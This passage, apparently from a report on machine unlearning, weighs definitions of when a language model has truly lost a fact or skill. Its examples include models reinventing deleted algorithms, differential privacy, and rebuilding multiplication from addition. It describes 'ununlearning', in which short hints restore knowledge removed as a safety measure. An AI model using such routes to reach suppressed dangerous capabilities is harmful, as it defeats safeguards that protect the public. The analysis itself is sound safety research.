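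Some of these inferences will be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that a single mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. A one-layer transformer can learn from few examples to associate a fact with its implication, whether the link is causal or coincidental. So if an edited model gives the deleted answer, it may have followed an accidental pattern in the kept data. The same mechanism could produce a false statement about a person, which is what Schrems complained about.

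Longer reasoning can help a model combine facts it still stores. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) illustrates this with the first concert of the band Oasis. A model that doesn't store the venue might still infer that it was the Boardwalk, because Oasis formed in Manchester and the Boardwalk was a famous music club there that hosted new bands. But the paper finds that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they already store. If this also holds for edited models, a "deleted" fact that appears after a long chain of reasoning is more likely to have survived the deletion than to have been inferred.

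Definitions of unlearning have begun to cover reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) requires that a model neither reveal forgotten information nor reconstruct it through the reasoning it writes before answering. But its formal goal is to remove the forget set's influence from the reasoning and the answer. The two requirements differ because a model retrained without the forget set always meets the formal goal but may still be able to reconstruct the information.

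### Reinventing a deleted algorithm

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could reconstruct 20 famous algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Algorithms suit this test because a computer can check whether a program works and runs fast enough.

For each algorithm, the researchers trained a model to give readable answers to questions about the algorithm without revealing how it works. A second model judged the answers and supplied the rewards. After training, between 90% and 96% of the answers to test questions, on average, revealed nothing about how the algorithm works. The researchers then gave the edited model programming problems that required the deleted algorithm or an equally efficient one. The model could run code, and after a failed submission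 another copy of it suggested what had gone wrong. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of help.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

These averages combine very different results for different algorithms. Gemma recovered Kadane's algorithm, a simple way to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in 98% of attempts without a hint. No model recovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices without step-by-step instructions, but with them Gemma succeeded 88% of the time. For nine of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without a hint.

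Zhao and colleagues treat these success rates as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent an algorithm, since some successes may come from knowledge that remained after training. Their training rewarded models for not disclosing an algorithm, so it may well have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. In a separate experiment, they left the weights of four models unchanged and only prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name, which cut the average success rate by 23 percentage points. A model can therefore fail because it lacks a cue, even though it still contains the algorithm.

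The success rates could also underestimate models' ability to reinvent a deleted algorithm. Removing one algorithm, which reverses a rearrangement used in data compression, lowered Gemma's score on a mathematics competition from 82% to 46%, so its failure to reinvent that algorithm may be partly due to general damage. The edited models also had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could reinvent.

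### Terry Gross's height

Database privacy researchers encountered a similar problem decades earlier. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database shouldn't let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) presents a proof by Dwork and Moni Naor that a useful database can't meet this requirement if its users may have outside knowledge.

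Her example concerns the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose Gross's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up that average and work out her height, even if the database contains no record of Gross.

A language model can help someone infer a judge's date of birth even after that date has been deleted from the model. Suppose someone hears that the judge was born on Albert Einstein's 82nd birthday. If they ask the model when Einstein was born, it answers 14 March 1879, and they can work out that the judge was born on 14 March 1961. No reasonable edit to protect the judge would delete Einstein's date of birth.

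The general proof uses the same trick as the example in which the weights record only whether two coins match. Suppose someone knows a yes-or-no secret and the answer to a yes-or-no question that the database can settle, and tells a reader only whether the two match. If the reader can't predict the database's answer, this clue is useless until they look the answer up.

A longer secret needs many such answers, and real answers are partly predictable. The proof therefore uses a function that distils them into a shorter string of almost random bits. Adding noise to the database doesn't prevent the attack, because error-correcting codes can compensate for it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, show that access to the database raises the chance of discovering the secret by at least

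1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^(−ℓ))

Here ℓ is the length of the secret in bits, and γ is the chance that the data contain no secret of that length. The chance of finding the secret from the database without any clue is at most μ, and ε measures how far the distilled bits are from random. If γ, μ and ε are each 0.01 and the secret has 20 bits, access raises the chance of finding the secret by about 97 percentage points.

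Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is arguably contrived, because someone who knows the data has to supply a specially made clue. They conclude that any promise about disclosure has to take outside knowledge into account, not that protecting privacy is hopeless. They write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". A database or language model that returned only random noise would be safe but not useful.

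Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's absolute demand with a relative one, which limits only what a person's own record adds to what others can learn. Somebody may still discover Gross's height, but not because she agreed to be in the database.

A developer can likewise claim to have removed a capability relative to the kept data, a limited amount of effort, or what people could do without the model.

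### No information beyond the kept data

Deeb and Roger require the edited weights to hold zero bits about the deleted answer, so a model fails if it infers the answer from data it was allowed to keep. A more forgiving definition counts only what the weights add to the kept data. With W for the edited weights, Y for the answer and R for the kept data, it requires

I(W; Y | R) = H(Y | R) − H(Y | R, W) = 0

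This quantity is the conditional mutual information. It measures how many bits the weights provide, on average, to someone who already has the kept data. The derivation that follows is this report's own. The most similar published idea is Xu and Strohmer's marginal unlearning, which also targets only what a record adds to the kept data. They contrast it with earlier methods that try to remove all information about a record, including what the rest of the data would reveal.

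Suppose Y is the result of Ann's fair coin toss. The deleted record gives the result, and the kept data include Ben's report, which is right 90% of the time. The edited model has lost the record but learned Ben's report. The weights therefore carry the same information as the report:

I(W; Y) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Someone who has the kept data has already read Ben's report. Their uncertainty is 0.47 bits with or without the weights, so

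I(W; Y | R) = 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 bits

The model therefore fails Deeb and Roger's definition but passes the relative one.

Now suppose the edit left a faint trace of the deleted record. The trace gives the right result 75% of the time, independently of Ben's mistakes. It agrees with Ben 70% of the time, and the result they share is then right in about 96% of cases. When they disagree, Ben is right in 75% of cases. The average uncertainty is about 0.40 bits, so the trace adds 0.07 bits to what the kept data reveal, and the model fails the test.

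A retrained model always passes, because its training uses only the kept data and random numbers unrelated to the answer. A model can also pass without resembling a retrained one. For example, a model that refuses every question about the coin and has lost Ben's report as well passes because it adds nothing.

This definition is stricter than Deeb and Roger's in one respect. Weights that record only whether Ann's coin matches a second coin hold zero bits about her toss on their own, but they add one bit if the kept data includes the second coin's result.

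The definition also deals sensibly with lucky guesses. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may be able to generate a deleted phone number because it has learned about phone numbers in general. Under the definition, this counts against the model only if its weights favour the right number more than the kept data justify.

The definition fails when the kept data fully determine the answer. H(Y | R) is then zero, so the definition doesn't require removing anything. Under the family rules, the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father determine who her child is, so even the original model, which still has the record meant to be deleted, passes.

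This result might be acceptable for her child, whom a reader of the kept data could identify anyway. But the definition also lets a model keep facts that no real reader could work out, because it assumes a reader with unlimited time and computing power. Suppose the kept data contain the number 8,633 and the deleted record gives its factors, 89 × 97. Anyone with a calculator can find these. Factoring a number with thousands of digits could be far beyond anyone's ability, but the number would still determine its factors, so a model that recited them from the deleted record would pass.

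### Not derivable within a stated effort

A limit on effort deals with the long number. On this definition, a developer has removed a fact k if

effort(k, given what the model keeps and the stated rules) > b

where b is a budget of reasoning steps, attempts or computing time. Most modern encryption rests on a similar promise, that breaking it would take too much computation, not that nobody could ever do it. A model that recites the factors fails this test, because reading them out takes almost no effort. So does a model that keeps the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, unless the budget is too small for even one deduction.

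*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a related test of whether AI can make scientific discoveries, and Zhao and colleagues turned that proposal into their experiment. A tester chooses a theorem and removes its "forget-closure" from the model, which covers every statement and paraphrase of the theorem, the intermediate results that imply it, and the chains of reasoning that lead to it. The model must then prove the theorem again from permitted axioms, and a program such as Lean checks the proof.

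The forget-closure makes little sense without a budget. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a closure of everything that implies the theorem would include the axioms, and the model would have nothing to reason from. The tester therefore has to decide how far back to delete, for example by deleting every result from which the theorem follows in ten steps or fewer and keeping the more distant ones.

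Whether an algorithm appears to have been removed can depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. Without a hint, Gemma recovered Prim's algorithm, which finds the links of least total length that connect a set of points, in 4 of 128 attempts (about 3%). The algorithm would probably look removed if the model had only one attempt, but not if it had 128. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking feedback from a stronger model, its average success rate rose from 21% to 37%, but it recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms with or without feedback.

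A claim of this kind can also go out of date, even if the edited model stays the same. A better reasoner may find a shorter derivation, bringing a fact that was beyond the budget within it. The developer should state which reasoner they used in the test and when they ran it.

### No cheaper with the model than without it

People who worry about dangerous knowledge mostly want to know whether a model makes it easier to get. This suggests comparing the cost of reaching some goal with the edited model and without it:

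C(with the model) ≥ (1 − ε) · C(without the model)

Suppose a capability counts as removed if the edited model reduces the time a user needs for a task by at most 10% (ε = 0.1), given access to the same libraries, search engines and other models. If a trained chemist needs 40 hours to plan a procedure without the edited model and 38 hours with it, the model passes. If a beginner needs 400 hours without it and 200 with it, the model fails for beginners. Anyone who claims a capability has been removed therefore has to state which users the claim covers.

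This test is attractive because the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the model recalled, inferred or relearned the answer, since all three save time. If the weights are public, the evaluator should use the time taken by the fastest approach with the model, counting fine-tuning as one of the options.

But the test doesn't address the judge's complaint well. If a public register gives the date of birth, the model saves nobody any effort and passes, even if the judge's records are still intact in the weights. Outside events can also change the result. If another developer releases a capable model, doing without the edited one takes less effort, so an edited model that used to fail may start to pass.

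A developer who promised that a model would save no effort for anyone, whatever they already knew, would be repeating Dalenius's demand. Someone who knows how Terry Gross's height compares with the average Lithuanian woman's can find Gross's height with one query to the database, but might have to organise a national survey without it. Dwork's proof therefore rules out that promise for any useful model. The developer can make it only for users with stated kinds of knowledge.

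### Multiplication rebuilt from addition

The earlier examples involved deleting a fact or a named algorithm. Suppose instead that a developer removes a general skill, multiplication, from a model that can still add. To calculate 47 × 23, the model can double 47 four times to get 94, 188, 376 and 752. Since 23 = 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, it then adds 752, 188, 94 and 47 to get 1,081. The calculation takes seven additions.

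The information-theoretic definition can't be used to test whether a model has lost the ability to multiply. An evaluator can imagine that the World Health Organization was founded in 1949 instead of 1948, but 47 × 23 can only be 1,081. Because the answer has zero entropy, every model meets the definition of removal, even an unedited one. The × sign could have had a different meaning, but a model that has forgotten the sign hasn't lost the ability to multiply.

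A budget gives a more useful answer, but the answer depends on the size of the numbers. Repeated addition works for 47 times 23. For two 20-digit numbers, it would take at least ten billion billion additions, while the doubling method needs only about 130. A model that retains the definition of multiplication but hasn't derived the doubling method can therefore multiply small numbers but not large ones, until someone gives it a one-sentence hint. The developer could reasonably claim that the model can't multiply 20-digit numbers within 10,000 tokens of unaided reasoning, but not that it can't multiply at all.

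Lee and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a reference model trained only on addition and subtraction. Comparing an edited model with it shows whether the edit left more knowledge of multiplication than the reference model has, but not whether the reference model could infer multiplication from what it learned.

The comparison of effort is too easy to pass for multiplication. Almost everyone has a calculator on their phone, so even the original model saves them no effort. This definition therefore suits rare skills better than common ones.

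A recent experiment shows how a model can build part of a skill that was completely absent from its training. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, when no programming languages existed (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). For comparison, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers a modern model with the same design and amount of training computation.

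*Introducing talkie*, the developers' own report, describes a test of such models on Python programming, with examples of other Python functions in the prompt. For one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model correctly wrote a function that decodes the message by moving each letter five places back.

The model's training data should contain no Python, unless some later text was included by mistake. A few examples and a general ability to recognise patterns were still enough for it to produce a working program, although this only meant changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which is much simpler than professional programming.

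### Whether an ability can be removed at all

One response to these difficulties is that removal is a relative notion but still a sound one. Differential privacy is relative too, and by giving up Dalenius's demand, researchers gained a guarantee they could prove and build into real systems. A claim that an ability is gone, given specific kept data, a budget and a set of users, can likewise be true or false, and other people can test it. Such a claim can also mark a real difference between abilities. After similar edits, the best model recovered Kadane's algorithm in nearly every attempt, while Strassen's was never recovered without detailed instructions.

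The opposing view is that removal is not a useful concept for abilities that rest on general competence. Blocking every route to such an ability would also delete the competence that makes the model worth having, and as long as that competence remains, a user can supply whatever is missing. Shumailov and colleagues, cited by Bogen and colleagues, call this "ununlearning", in which a prompt reintroduces the forgotten knowledge and the model behaves as if it had never lost it. Zhao and colleagues' step-by-step hints had a similar effect.

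On the relative view, a model's success with hints doesn't show that it still had the deleted knowledge, because the hints contain what was missing. This is right, but it may not reassure a regulator. Many hints are short and easy to find, so removal in this sense offers little protection against someone who uses one.

Which view is more convincing seems to depend on the knowledge an ability requires. Reasoning can rebuild anything that follows from what the model keeps, including all of arithmetic and much of programming. It can't produce the year the World Health Organization was founded, or the result of an experiment, from knowledge that has no bearing on either. Making a dangerous chemical probably requires both kinds of knowledge. General chemistry suggests an approach, but some steps may depend on temperatures and quantities that somebody had to measure.

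If a developer removes those measurements and any scattered evidence that a model could infer them from, even a model that reasons better may be unable to recover them. The sceptical view is therefore strongest for mathematics and programming, and weaker for abilities that depend on experimental details.
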